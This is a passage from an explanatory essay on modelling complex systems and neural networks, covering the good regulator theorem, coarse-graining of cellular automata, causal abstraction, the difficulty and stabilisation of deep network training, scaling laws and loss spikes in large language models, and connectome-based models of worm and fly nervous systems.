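Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Taking the action that leads to the more common outcome overall more often would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator is not optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a simpler regulator can always take just one of them.

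Conant and Ashby's summary describes the regulator as "isomorphic" with the system, which normally means that no information is lost, but the function h may give many states the same action. Suppose a house loses heat equally fast on a still, cold day and on a windy, mild day. The best heater runs at the same setting on both, so nobody could tell from the setting which kind of day it was. A regulator needs only the distinctions that change what it should do, and there may be far fewer of these than the system has states.

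The word "model" also has a very weak meaning here. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely copies its input counts as a model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition covers systems that do not use an internal model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator instead of only the simplest. In their version, an observer can always interpret the regulator as having beliefs that it updates, though they accept that the resulting model may be trivial.

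Wentworth gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives some information early and some later, and the later information determines which of a wide range of tasks it faces. To do as well as possible on all of them while storing as little as possible, it has to keep exactly the probabilities of the system's relevant states, given the early information. Even then, it can discard any early information that doesn't affect those probabilities.

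### Irreducible systems with predictable summaries

Some systems may not allow any shortcut. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after a million steps is to run all million steps. He suggested that such processes are why people have so much trouble modelling complex systems.

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new value to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all of them in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They grouped cells into blocks, gave each block a summary value, and looked for a simpler rule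 that works on the summaries. Running the original rule and then summarizing has to give exactly the same result as summarizing first and then running the simpler rule, for every starting row.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours were 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. Three new 1s in a row depend on five old cells, and checking every possibility shows that only 11111 produces them. A block of three 1s therefore requires nine 1s three steps earlier, filling that block and the one on each side. So the block values, read every three steps, follow rule 128, in which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. Rule 128 is easy to predict because stretches of 1s shrink from both ends and disappear.

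The discarded details affect the future of rule 146. Two rows with the same summary can develop quite differently cell by cell, but their summaries will always match.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, though many of these are less useful than one might expect. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is irreducible, because it can carry out any computation, but the predictable summary they found for it is trivial. It marks only blocks with the pattern 01010, which never appears after the starting row, so the summary is always 0 from then on. They could not coarse-grain rule 30, another rule with random-looking behaviour, and did not know whether more computing power would help. Their work shows that an irreducible system can still be predictable in some respects, but those may not be respects anybody cares about.

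### Causal abstraction

An explanation of a trained network is also a coarse-graining, and it can be tested in a similar way. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the explanation as causal models, in which some variables determine others. The explanation has fewer variables, each standing for a group of variables in the network. It is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the explanation has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network.

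One kind of intervention runs the network on one input but gives part of it the value it would have had on another. The nine-parameter network, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂, is small enough to try this by hand. Consider two explanations of how it detects that exactly one input is 1:

- *Either but not both.* h₁ stands for "at least one input is on" and h₂ for "both are on". The answer is yes if the first holds and the second does not.
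- *One alone.* h₁ stands for "only the first input is on" and h₂ for "only the second is on". The answer is yes if either holds.

Both explanations give the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose we run the network on (1, 0) but give h₁ the value it has on (0, 1). If the "one alone" explanation were right, this would switch off "only the first input is on" and change the output to 0. But h₁ is 1 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the output stays 1, which shows that the "one alone" explanation is wrong about how the network works.

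Whether the explanation "either but not both" is completely faithful depends on how precisely we read the network's output. If an output above one-half counts as yes and anything else as no, the explanation gives the right answer for all six combinations of values the hidden units can take under these interventions. It fails if the exact output matters, because taking h₁ from (1, 0) and h₂ from (1, 1) makes the network output −1, which the explanation doesn't allow.

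For large networks, researchers usually settle for an approximate match between the explanation and the network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes mechanistic interpretability of large language models as aiming at approximate causal abstraction, and Geiger and colleagues measure the approximation by how often interventions on the explanation and the network give the same result. Researchers also have to limit how the explanation's variables may correspond to the network's. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that without such a limit, any explanation can be matched to any network, because a sufficiently complicated translation between their variables can perform the computation itself.

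### Trading fidelity for length

Gauderis and colleagues try to define a good compromise exactly. They count the length of an explanation in bits, then add the bits needed to correct it until it reproduces the network. A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections. They let the user choose how much error to tolerate, rather than simply minimizing the total, because people know a trained network exactly, unlike a system they see only through noisy data. The best explanation is then the shortest one within that limit. The limit applies to each part of the network that the explanation covers, so getting the final output right is not enough.

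The function from the previous section, parity on 20 inputs with 1,000 random exceptions, shows how the error limit affects the model's length. Listing every exception takes about 11,500 bits. If the user accepts 500 errors, the model needs to list only the other 500 exceptions, which takes about 6,200 bits. If the user accepts one error per thousand inputs, the one-line parity rule is enough by itself.

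A description can also get shorter without any loss of fidelity. Gauderis and colleagues analyse a small classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input features. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 bits for each component or connection in the diagram. As a single block, the classifier has 256 parameters and takes 2,096 bits to describe. Splitting it into a shared part, an animal part and a colour part reduces this to 1,824 bits. The colour part does not need its input from the shared part, so removing that connection reduces the total to 1,744 bits and shows that the network handles colour separately.

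Those bits measure the length of the network's description. Gauderis and colleagues add a separate measure of how hard the parts are for a person to interpret. A shorter description may be a worse explanation if its parts are harder to interpret. They can calculate description length automatically, but difficulty of interpretation depends on the reader. They argue that the two should fall together, partly based on a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. The classifier is a simple illustration and doesn't test that conjecture.

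### Gas atoms and trained weights

Lillicrap and Kording do not think the success of statistical physics carries over to brains. Gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose their history, whereas each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that effectively goes back to the animal's birth. They accept that a lossy model might usefully predict something like eye movements, but they deny that a compact model could do what a brain does in areas where the world has no compact description.

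Swapping two molecules of the same kind in a gas changes nothing, but swapping two weights in a trained network can change its output. For the input (1, 0), the nine-parameter network outputs 1, but swapping its two output weights, 1 and −2, makes it output −2.

A short model can be enough even when the parts are not interchangeable. The 48 parameters of the cell model describe different reactions, but 12 were enough because changes in some parameters could compensate for changes in others. The more serious difficulty arises when parameters cannot compensate for each other. A model might store a thousand unrelated facts, with one parameter for each, and be tested on all of them equally. Each parameter then affects only one answer, and no other parameter can make up for a change in it. The Fisher information matrix has a thousand equal eigenvalues, so no combination of parameters is sloppy.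 In 2009, Transtrum and colleagues wrote that models would probably not be sloppy if the data measured each parameter individually.

A language model has to store many facts like those about balloons, but it also has to follow regularities such as grammar, where one rule covers many sentences. Coarse-graining is much more likely to work for the regularities. It may also work for how a network looks up a fact, even if the facts themselves have no short summary. An explanation could correctly describe how the network identifies the object a question is about and retrieves what it has stored, but predicting its answers about balloons would still require the list of facts.

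## Why large networks were hard to train, and what made it possible

A network can store facts only if training finds weights that store them, and in the 1980s there were good reasons to doubt that it would. Backpropagation, which calculates the slope of the loss for every weight by working backwards from the output, had recently made it practical to train hidden layers, but it was very slow. Computer scientists wanted to know whether a better method might exist or whether the task itself was hard.

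### Training three units

Judd (1988), in *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning*, proved that finding weights that make a given network reproduce a set of examples is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether proposed weights work, but a fast method that always found such weights would also yield fast methods for the travelling salesman problem and many others for which none is known. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Blum and Rivest report in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that Judd also showed the problem stays NP-complete if the network has to get only two-thirds of the examples right.

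Judd's networks had irregular connections and more hidden units for larger problems, so small, regular networks might still have been easy to train. Blum and Rivest proved that training is hard even for a network with two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs +1 if the sum is above a threshold and −1 if it isn't.

Their proof turns a known hard puzzle into a training problem. The puzzle is to divide people into two groups so that no committee falls entirely within one group. Suppose there are three people and two committees, {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The network gets one input per person. It should give a positive output for 000 and for each committee (110, 011), and a negative output for each person alone (100, 010, 001). Putting persons 1 and 3 in one group and person 2 in the other solves the puzzle and also gives the network's weights. The two hidden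 units below each have a threshold of −½, and the output is positive only if both weighted sums are above it.

| Input | −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ | 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | + |
| 100 | −1 | 3 | − |
| 010 | 3 | −1 | − |
| 001 | −1 | 3 | − |
| 110 | 2 | 2 | + |
| 011 | 2 | 2 | + |

A division that puts persons 1 and 2 in the same group cannot work, because one hidden unit would have to reject both 100 and 010 while accepting 000. Either person's weight alone would then bring the sum below the threshold, and the two together would bring it lower still, so the unit would also reject 110, which should be positive. Blum and Rivest add six more examples to stop the output unit from combining the hidden units in some other way. A program that could always train this network perfectly could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind.

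Abrahamsen and colleagues later strengthened this result in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*. They showed that getting a network's total error below a given level is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most experts expect that problem to be harder than anything in NP. If it is, there isn't always a quick way even to check an answer.

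The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show that a network is hard to train on photographs or sentences. They show that any training method becomes impractical on some sets of examples as the problem grows. Unlike collections of photographs, the examples in the proofs are built to encode a committee puzzle. The theorems also apply only to a network fixed in advance, and Blum and Rivest pointed out that a different network, or a different encoding of the inputs, might make the same examples easy to learn.

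Some hard cases are natural, though. Parity can be described in one line, but suppose that only some of the inputs count and the network has to discover which. Any two such parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the slopes, averaged over many examples, are almost the same whichever rule is right. They therefore give gradient descent almost no information about which rule to learn. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried this in 2017 and found that with about 30 inputs, training did no better than guessing in any reasonable time.

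### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

Unlimited computing time would get round NP-completeness, but not every other obstacle. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen studied networks that reconstruct an image from too few measurements, as in a fast MRI scan, in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (2022). They call a network stable if a small change in the measurements makes only a small change in the image. For any whole number K above 2, they constructed a class of problems for which a network accurate to K digits exists, but no algorithm can be relied on to find it more than half the time. An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but it may need an arbitrarily large amount of training data. A limited amount is enough for K − 2 digits.

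The difficulty arises because a computer reads only finitely many digits of a number. Suppose the task is to choose x₁ and x₂ so that a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1 while keeping |x₁| + |x₂| as small as possible, where a₁ and a₂ are both close to 1. If a₁ is slightly larger than a₂, the answer is close to (1, 0). If a₂ is slightly larger, it is close to (0, 1). An algorithm may read many digits of a₁ and a₂ without finding a difference. It can't keep reading until one appears, because the numbers may be equal, so at some point it must choose an answer, and the next digit may show that answer to be far from the correct one. In its account of the work, the University of Cambridge quotes Hansen comparing it to Turing's argument that some problems can't be solved with any amount of computing power.

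Colbrook, Antun and Hansen also proved that, under conditions MRI typically meets, an algorithm can compute networks that are both stable and accurate, with an error that shrinks exponentially as layers are added. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a related limit for classification. On many simple problems, training a network of fixed design produces one that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist. These limits are serious for anyone who needs a guarantee, such as a radiologist, but they don't stop training from reaching a low average loss, which is the only goal of a language model's training.

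### Twenty factors of one-quarter

What held researchers back in practice was depth. Take a chain of L layers with one unit each, where every unit multiplies the previous activation by its weight and applies a function f. If the first weight, w₁, changes a little, the first activation changes, which changes the second, and so on up to the output. The slope of the loss with respect to w₁ is therefore a product:

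slope for w₁ = (slope of the loss at the output) × w_L f′(z_L) × … × w₂ f′(z₂) × f′(z₁) x

Here x is the input, z is the sum a unit receives, and f′(z) is the slope of f at z. Each layer after the first contributes a factor of w f′(z).

Early networks mostly used the sigmoid function, f(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose slope is never more than 0.25. With weights of 1, passing back through twenty layers multiplies the gradient by at most 0.25²⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³, so the first layer hardly changes while the last learns at a normal pace. If the factors are larger than 1, the gradient instead grows very large, and a single training step can move the weights far from useful values.

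| Factor per layer | 20 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 14,000 |
| 1.5 | 3,300 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in recurrent networks in his 1991 diploma thesis, and Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published their own analysis of it in 1994. Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and use the same weights at every step, so for training purposes they are as deep as the sequence is long. Bengio and his colleagues proved that a recurrent network needs factors smaller than 1 to retain information despite noise, but that with such factors, the slopes it would use to learn what to retain vanish.

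In a layer with many units, the factor is a matrix, which can stretch some directions and shrink others, so a deep network can have exploding and vanishing gradients at the same time.

### Keeping the product near one

The simplest remedy is to choose the starting weights so that the factors begin close to 1. Suppose each layer has 1,000 units with random weights of typical size 0.01, and each unit sets negative sums to zero. The sum of 1,000 random products is about 0.01 × √1000 ≈ 0.32 times the typical size of the inputs, and this cutoff reduces it to about 0.22. After twenty layers the signal is about 10⁻¹³ of its original size, and the slopes shrink similarly on the way back. Starting weights of typical size √(2/1000) ≈ 0.045 make the factor 1. Xavier Glorot and Bengio worked out a rule of this kind in 2010, and Kaiming He and colleagues adapted it in 2015 to units with a cutoff. The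 rule controls the product only at the start, because training changes the weights.

Another remedy was the cutoff function max(0, z), which the nine-parameter network uses. Its slope is exactly 1 when z is positive, while the sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25. Along any path through units where z is positive, the activation function therefore contributes only factors of 1 to the product, which leaves just the weights. However, units can get stuck at zero, as in the nine-parameter network.

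Normalisation controls the factors during training. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015. It takes each unit's weighted sum of inputs, subtracts the average of that sum over a batch of examples, and divides by the standard deviation. If all of a layer's weights double, the sums, their averages and their standard deviations also double, so the result doesn't change. The overall size of the weights therefore no longer affects the factor. In one of Ioffe and Szegedy's experiments, an image classifier with batch normalisation matched the original classifier's accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. Language models use a variant that averages over the units in a layer instead of over a batch.

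With these remedies in place, researchers expected deeper networks to do better. Later in 2015, He and three colleagues at Microsoft trained plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on a standard set of small photographs. The deeper network had higher error on the training photographs as well as on new ones, so overfitting could not explain the result. The 56-layer network could in principle have matched the 20-layer one, because its first layers could copy the smaller network while the other 36 passed their input along unchanged, but gradient descent didn't find such a solution. Vanishing gradients were probably not the cause, since the networks used batch normalisation and He's team checked that the slopes had a healthy size.

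Their solution was to make each layer pass its input along by default. In a residual network, a layer computes a change F(x) and adds it to its input, so its output is x + F(x). If F is zero, the input passes through unchanged. Each layer's factor in the product becomes 1 + F′. If F′ is 0.05 in every layer, twenty layers give 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7, while twenty plain layers with a factor of 0.05 would give about 10⁻²⁶. With residual connections, the 56-layer network had a lower error than the 20-layer one. The team later trained a network with more than 1,000 layers to a training error below 0.1%, although it did worse on new photographs than one with 110 layers.

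Each residual layer also resembles one small step in solving a differential equation numerically. *Stable tensor neural networks for efficient deep learning* describes how researchers use this resemblance to design networks in which signals stay bounded no matter how many layers they pass through.

Adaptive optimisers compensate for the product without changing it. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's own recent slopes. If one weight has slopes around 1 and another has slopes around a millionth, ordinary gradient descent moves the second a millionth as far as the first, while Adam moves both by similar amounts. This doesn't help if noise or rounding error has swamped the small slopes, because Adam then magnifies the error.

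### More parameters than examples

Extra units also make training easier, even when the network doesn't need them. Suppose someone trains the nine-parameter network from random weights, with the biases starting at zero. A hidden unit whose two incoming weights are both negative is stuck at zero for all four inputs. Each unit has a 1/4 chance of this, so both are stuck in one run out of 16. With twenty hidden units, the chance that all of them are stuck is less than one in a trillion.

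A more general reason applies when the network has more parameters than training examples. Suppose a network has 1,000 training examples and a hidden layer of 2,000 units whose incoming weights are random and fixed. The 2,000 output weights must satisfy 1,000 linear equations to fit every example exactly, and these equations normally have infinitely many solutions. The squared loss, as a function of the output weights, has no local minima worse than the global minimum, and gradient descent reaches a solution near its starting point. With only 500 hidden units, there would usually be no exact solution, and the network would have to learn better hidden units first. Mathematicians have since proved similar results for networks in which every layer trains, but usually only for layers far wider than anyone uses.

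In 1988, Blum and Rivest found a case in which a larger model is easier to train than a smaller one. They showed that training a three-unit network whose output is positive when its two hidden units disagree can also be NP-complete. The hidden units disagree when one unit's weighted sum of inputs is above its threshold and the other's is below, so the product of the two differences between sum and threshold is negative. Multiplied out, that product is a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of pairs of inputs. A single unit that receives these pairwise products as extra inputs can therefore compute the same function, and a standard method called linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. With 100 inputs, the three-unit network has about 200 parameters and the single unit has about 5,000.

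*Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* reports a similar pattern with gradient-based training. A deep network can solve the task exactly while being exponentially smaller than an equivalent shallow one, but a network of exactly that size was much harder to train. Adding a few neurons, mainly in the first hidden layer, solved the problem, as did building the task's structure into the first layer. This suggests that extra neurons partly make up for not knowing that structure.

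In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave 50,000 photographs random labels and trained an ordinary image network with about 1.6 million parameters on them. The network learned every label. It could only have memorised them, because random labels, like the random function of 20 inputs, have no regularity to discover. This is strong evidence that fitting a large network is easy in practice.

However, developers train large language models on many more tokens than the models have parameters, usually with few repeats, and nobody expects the training loss to reach zero. The argument from 1,000 equations and 2,000 unknowns therefore doesn't directly explain why these models train well. Wide layers probably still help by giving gradient descent many directions in which to reduce the loss, but this is closer to a rule of thumb than a theorem.

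### Predicting the loss of a larger network

Being able to train a larger network is not a reason to pay for one. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI supplied a reason in 2020, when they found that the loss of a language model falls smoothly as a power of its size, its data and its computing. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a combined formula in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

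N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The loss per token is measured in natural-logarithm units, each about 1.44 bits. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Ten times as many parameters reduce the parameter term by slightly more than half, and ten times as many tokens reduce the data term by slightly less than half.

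DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss comes from the data term, 0.25, so Gopher was too large for its data. Hoffmann's team used a similar amount of computing to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on most tests. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing.

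Laboratories now use such curves to choose a design as well as a size. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a model built as a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 384 small networks, or experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token, so the model can have many parameters without using them all at once. In small experiments, Moonshot found that adding experts while keeping eight active steadily lowered the loss. Reaching a loss of 1.5 took 1.69 times as much computing with 64 experts as with 384. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the developers of another family of models chose their mix of training text by predicting test scores at full scale.

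Training a large network also requires choosing settings, such as the size of each training step, and searching for the best ones at full size would take too much compute. In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how to change the starting weights and step sizes with a network's width so that the best settings for a narrow network remain the best for a wide one. They tuned a model of 40 million parameters and used the resulting settings to train one of 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the large run.

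*No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a 30-billion-parameter model, gives reasons to be cautious about extrapolation. It cites Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who refitted Hoffmann's data and obtained different constants, including an unavoidable loss of about 1.82 instead of 1.69. Differences that look minor among small models can become large after trillions of tokens. Extrapolating from a series of small runs also depends on size being the only thing that changes, but real projects change their data, code and design along the way. The team used its two pilot runs to find faults instead of extrapolating scores.

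### Loss spikes in trillion-parameter runs

The developers of these recent models trained them on more than ten tokens for every parameter:

| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII and Xinxu AI's 801 | 30 billion | 3 billion | 11.8 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion |
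| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion |

In July 2026 Moonshot released a larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to *Kimi K3* (2026).

A common failure at this size is the loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss that may fade by itself or ruin the run. Moonshot traced one cause to attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For each pair of tokens, an attention head multiplies a query vector from the later token with a key vector from the earlier one. The result, called a logit, goes through an exponential function, which determines how much the later token draws on the earlier one. Moonshot trained a test model of 53 billion parameters with Muon, an optimiser that adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that it is about equally strong in every direction. The model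 learned more per token with Muon than with AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, but the largest logits soon passed 1,000. With logits that large, nearly all the attention can go to one token, and a small change in the weights can shift it to another.

Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks each head after every step. If the largest logit is above 100, it shrinks the query and key weights just enough to bring the logit back to 100. For a logit of 400, it would halve both sets of weights, and the same two tokens would then produce 100. Moonshot reports that K2 trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike. According to a Chinese-language commentary, *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), the appendix to Moonshot's report shows that 12.7% of the heads needed clipping at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and none did after that.

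DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had a harder time with its V4 model. At the end of 2024 it had reported that the 671-billion-parameter V3 trained without any unrecoverable spikes or rollbacks to an earlier saved copy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that rollbacks got V4's training going again, but the spikes came back. The engineers noticed that spikes always came with extreme values in the expert layers, and that the router seemed to make these values worse. Two measures helped. One lets the router choose experts using slightly older parameters than the rest of the network, which breaks the feedback between them. This slows training by about 20%, so the software switches it on only after a spike. The other limits certain values inside the experts to between −10 and 10. DeepSeek says it has no full theoretical explanation of why either measure works.

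DeepSeek did have a theory for another part of V4, which again involves a product of factors. V4 carries four parallel copies of the signal from layer to layer, and a matrix mixes the copies at each layer. With unrestricted matrices, training often became unstable when many layers were stacked. If each matrix stretched some direction by a factor of 1.1, the model's 61 layers would stretch it by a factor of more than 300. DeepSeek therefore requires the entries of each matrix to be zero or more and every row and column to add up to 1. Such a matrix takes weighted averages of the copies, so no signal comes out larger than it went in. For example, the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) leaves the signal (1, 1) unchanged and shrinks (1, −1) to (0.4, −0.4). Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the guarantee holds at any depth.

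Ordinary residual connections also dilute the output of early layers in very deep networks. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that each layer adds its output to a running total, so by layer 93 of Kimi K3 the early layers' outputs would make up very little of that total. K3 therefore lets later layers fetch the output of earlier groups of layers directly.

K3 also has 896 experts in most layers and uses 16 of them for each token. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that a few experts can receive most of the tokens, improve faster, and then receive even more, while others get none and stop learning, like a hidden unit stuck at zero. DeepSeek's earlier method lowers the scores of overloaded experts by a fixed amount after each step. With nearly a thousand experts, this correction is either too slow or overshoots.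 K3's method instead uses the router's scores to calculate the size of the correction each expert needs. Moonshot also added a normalisation step and an activation function whose output cannot exceed 100, to keep the experts' outputs from exploding.

Some faults are hard to see even with complete records. In a pilot run for the model in *No Second Run*, the average balance among experts looked normal even though layers 15 and 18 were badly unbalanced. AI agents that searched the logs helped the team trace such problems across its data, code and settings, and they resolved five in about a month. With these fixes and better data, the average test score after a trillion tokens rose from 47.8 in the first pilot to 56.8 in the main run. The team changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

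Hardware failures also interrupt training. In 2024, Meta reported that its training of Llama 3, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 graphics processors was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused roughly three-quarters of the interruptions. Because the software regularly saved the state of the run and usually restarted it without human help, the processors still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

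### What limits training now

The worst-case theorems of the 1980s are still correct, but people were wrong to fear that they made large networks impossible to train. Depth is no longer a barrier either. Kaiming He's team trained a network with more than 1,000 layers a decade ago, and current language models use far fewer because of cost and speed. The remaining limits are practical, and a laboratory can push each of them back by spending more or finding a better method.

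Good text is running short. Moonshot chose Muon for K2 largely because it learns more from each token, and it also had a language model rewrite some of the best documents in different styles. In a test with an early version of K2, training ten times on the same encyclopedia text gave a score of 23.8% on a set of factual questions, while training once on each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%. Rewriting helps a model absorb facts that are already in the text, but it can't supply facts that nobody has written down, and Moonshot warns that it may introduce errors. The developers of *K2-Horizon* used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. (For brains and cells, the data that a model needs often don't exist yet.)

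The cost of training limits how much developers can learn from a failed run. DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3 took 2.8 million processor-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, not counting earlier research and experiments. The much smaller model in *No Second Run* took hundreds of thousands of processor-hours over several months, and its developers could afford only one full run. Any extra training work, such as making the network easier to interpret, would have to be paid for from the same budget.

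Cost also explains why researchers know more about how to keep training stable than about why their methods work. To find out exactly why one of DeepSeek's measures stops the spikes, researchers would have to repeat long stretches of a very large run with and without it, possibly many times. A laboratory that has stopped the spikes has little reason to pay for that, and its next model may have a new design that fails in a new way.

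## Network models of brains and cells

Researchers who model brains often want each part of the model to match a part of the brain, so they let each unit stand for a particular neuron and each connection for the synapses between two neurons. A language model only has to match text, and its developers don't mind if it works differently from a person. These brain models are about as close as anyone has come to Rosenblueth and Wiener's ideal of modeling a cat with another cat.

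### A worm with 302 neurons

In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the wiring of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. They traced the wiring through electron microscope images of thin slices of the worm, and counted 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses between them and some 600 electrical junctions. It is still not possible to predict a worm's behaviour from this wiring alone.

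One reason is that a wiring diagram, or connectome, leaves out most of the numbers a model needs. The images show which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another, and often not whether it excites or inhibits it. A wiring diagram of the nine-parameter network would show its six connections, but not that one has a weight of −2. If that weight were +2, the network would output 4 instead of the correct 0 when both inputs are 1.

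Another reason is that neurons also communicate outside the wiring, by releasing molecules called neuropeptides that drift to other cells. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The anatomy predicted these responses poorly. The Transmitter reports that in a later analysis from Leifer's laboratory, the best-connected neurons by anatomy were mostly different from the best-connected by measured influence. Sophie Dvali, who worked on the study, suggests that some well-wired cells may be active only in certain situations. If so, part of the mismatch arises because researchers haven't observed the worm in enough situations.

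Modellers have therefore fitted the missing numbers to recordings of neural activity. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* mentions a whole-brain worm model fitted this way. In 2024 a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence connected a model of 136 of the worm's neurons to a simulated body, which crawls in a zigzag much as a worm does. But many other sets of connection strengths might produce the same crawling.

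### Two models of the fly

The fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, yet its wiring has been more useful to modellers. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) models the pathways that detect motion. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections, but only 734 free parameters. All neurons of one type share a resting voltage and a response time. Within each kind of connection, every synapse has the same strength, so a connection's total strength is proportional to its number of synapses. Without the wiring data, the team would have had to estimate more than a million parameters.

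The team fit the 734 numbers by showing the network clips from *Sintel*, an animated film, and training it by gradient descent to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. They used no recordings of neural activity. A second, smaller network computed the estimate using only one instant of the simulated neurons' activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the results of 26 experimental studies. Some neurons in the fly's eye respond more when a light comes on and others when it goes off. Experimenters had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the median prediction was right for all of them, while the single best version was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 neurons detect motion and that the cells feeding them don't. They wrongly predicted how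 one cell type, Tm4, responds to brief flashes.

A network with the right wiring and random values for the 734 parameters also predicts the on/off preferences well, but it poorly predicts which neurons respond to which direction of motion. Predicting the direction preferences well requires both the detailed wiring and the training.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the fly's whole central brain, about 127,400 neurons, and fitted a single number, the effect of one synapse. Each simulated neuron rests at −52 millivolts. Spikes arriving through excitatory synapses raise its voltage, spikes through inhibitory ones lower it, and between spikes it drifts back towards rest. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires and resets. With the value they chose, it would take simultaneous spikes through a little over 160 excitatory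 synapses to make a resting neuron fire.

When the researchers activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in one run out of 100. They then activated 106 types of cell, first in the model and then, using light, in live flies. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and ten of them did so in the live flies. Four of the other 95 types also lifted it.

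The model's predictions in this screen were 95% correct, but a model that always predicted "no" would have scored 87%, because few cells lift the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of all 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiment, or 84% without this screen. I find their result on a little-understood group of taste neurons more convincing. The model predicted that these neurons suppress feeding, although other researchers had thought they made food attractive. It also predicted that, unlike bitter-sensing neurons, they can't override a strong taste of sugar. Experiments on live flies agreed with both predictions.

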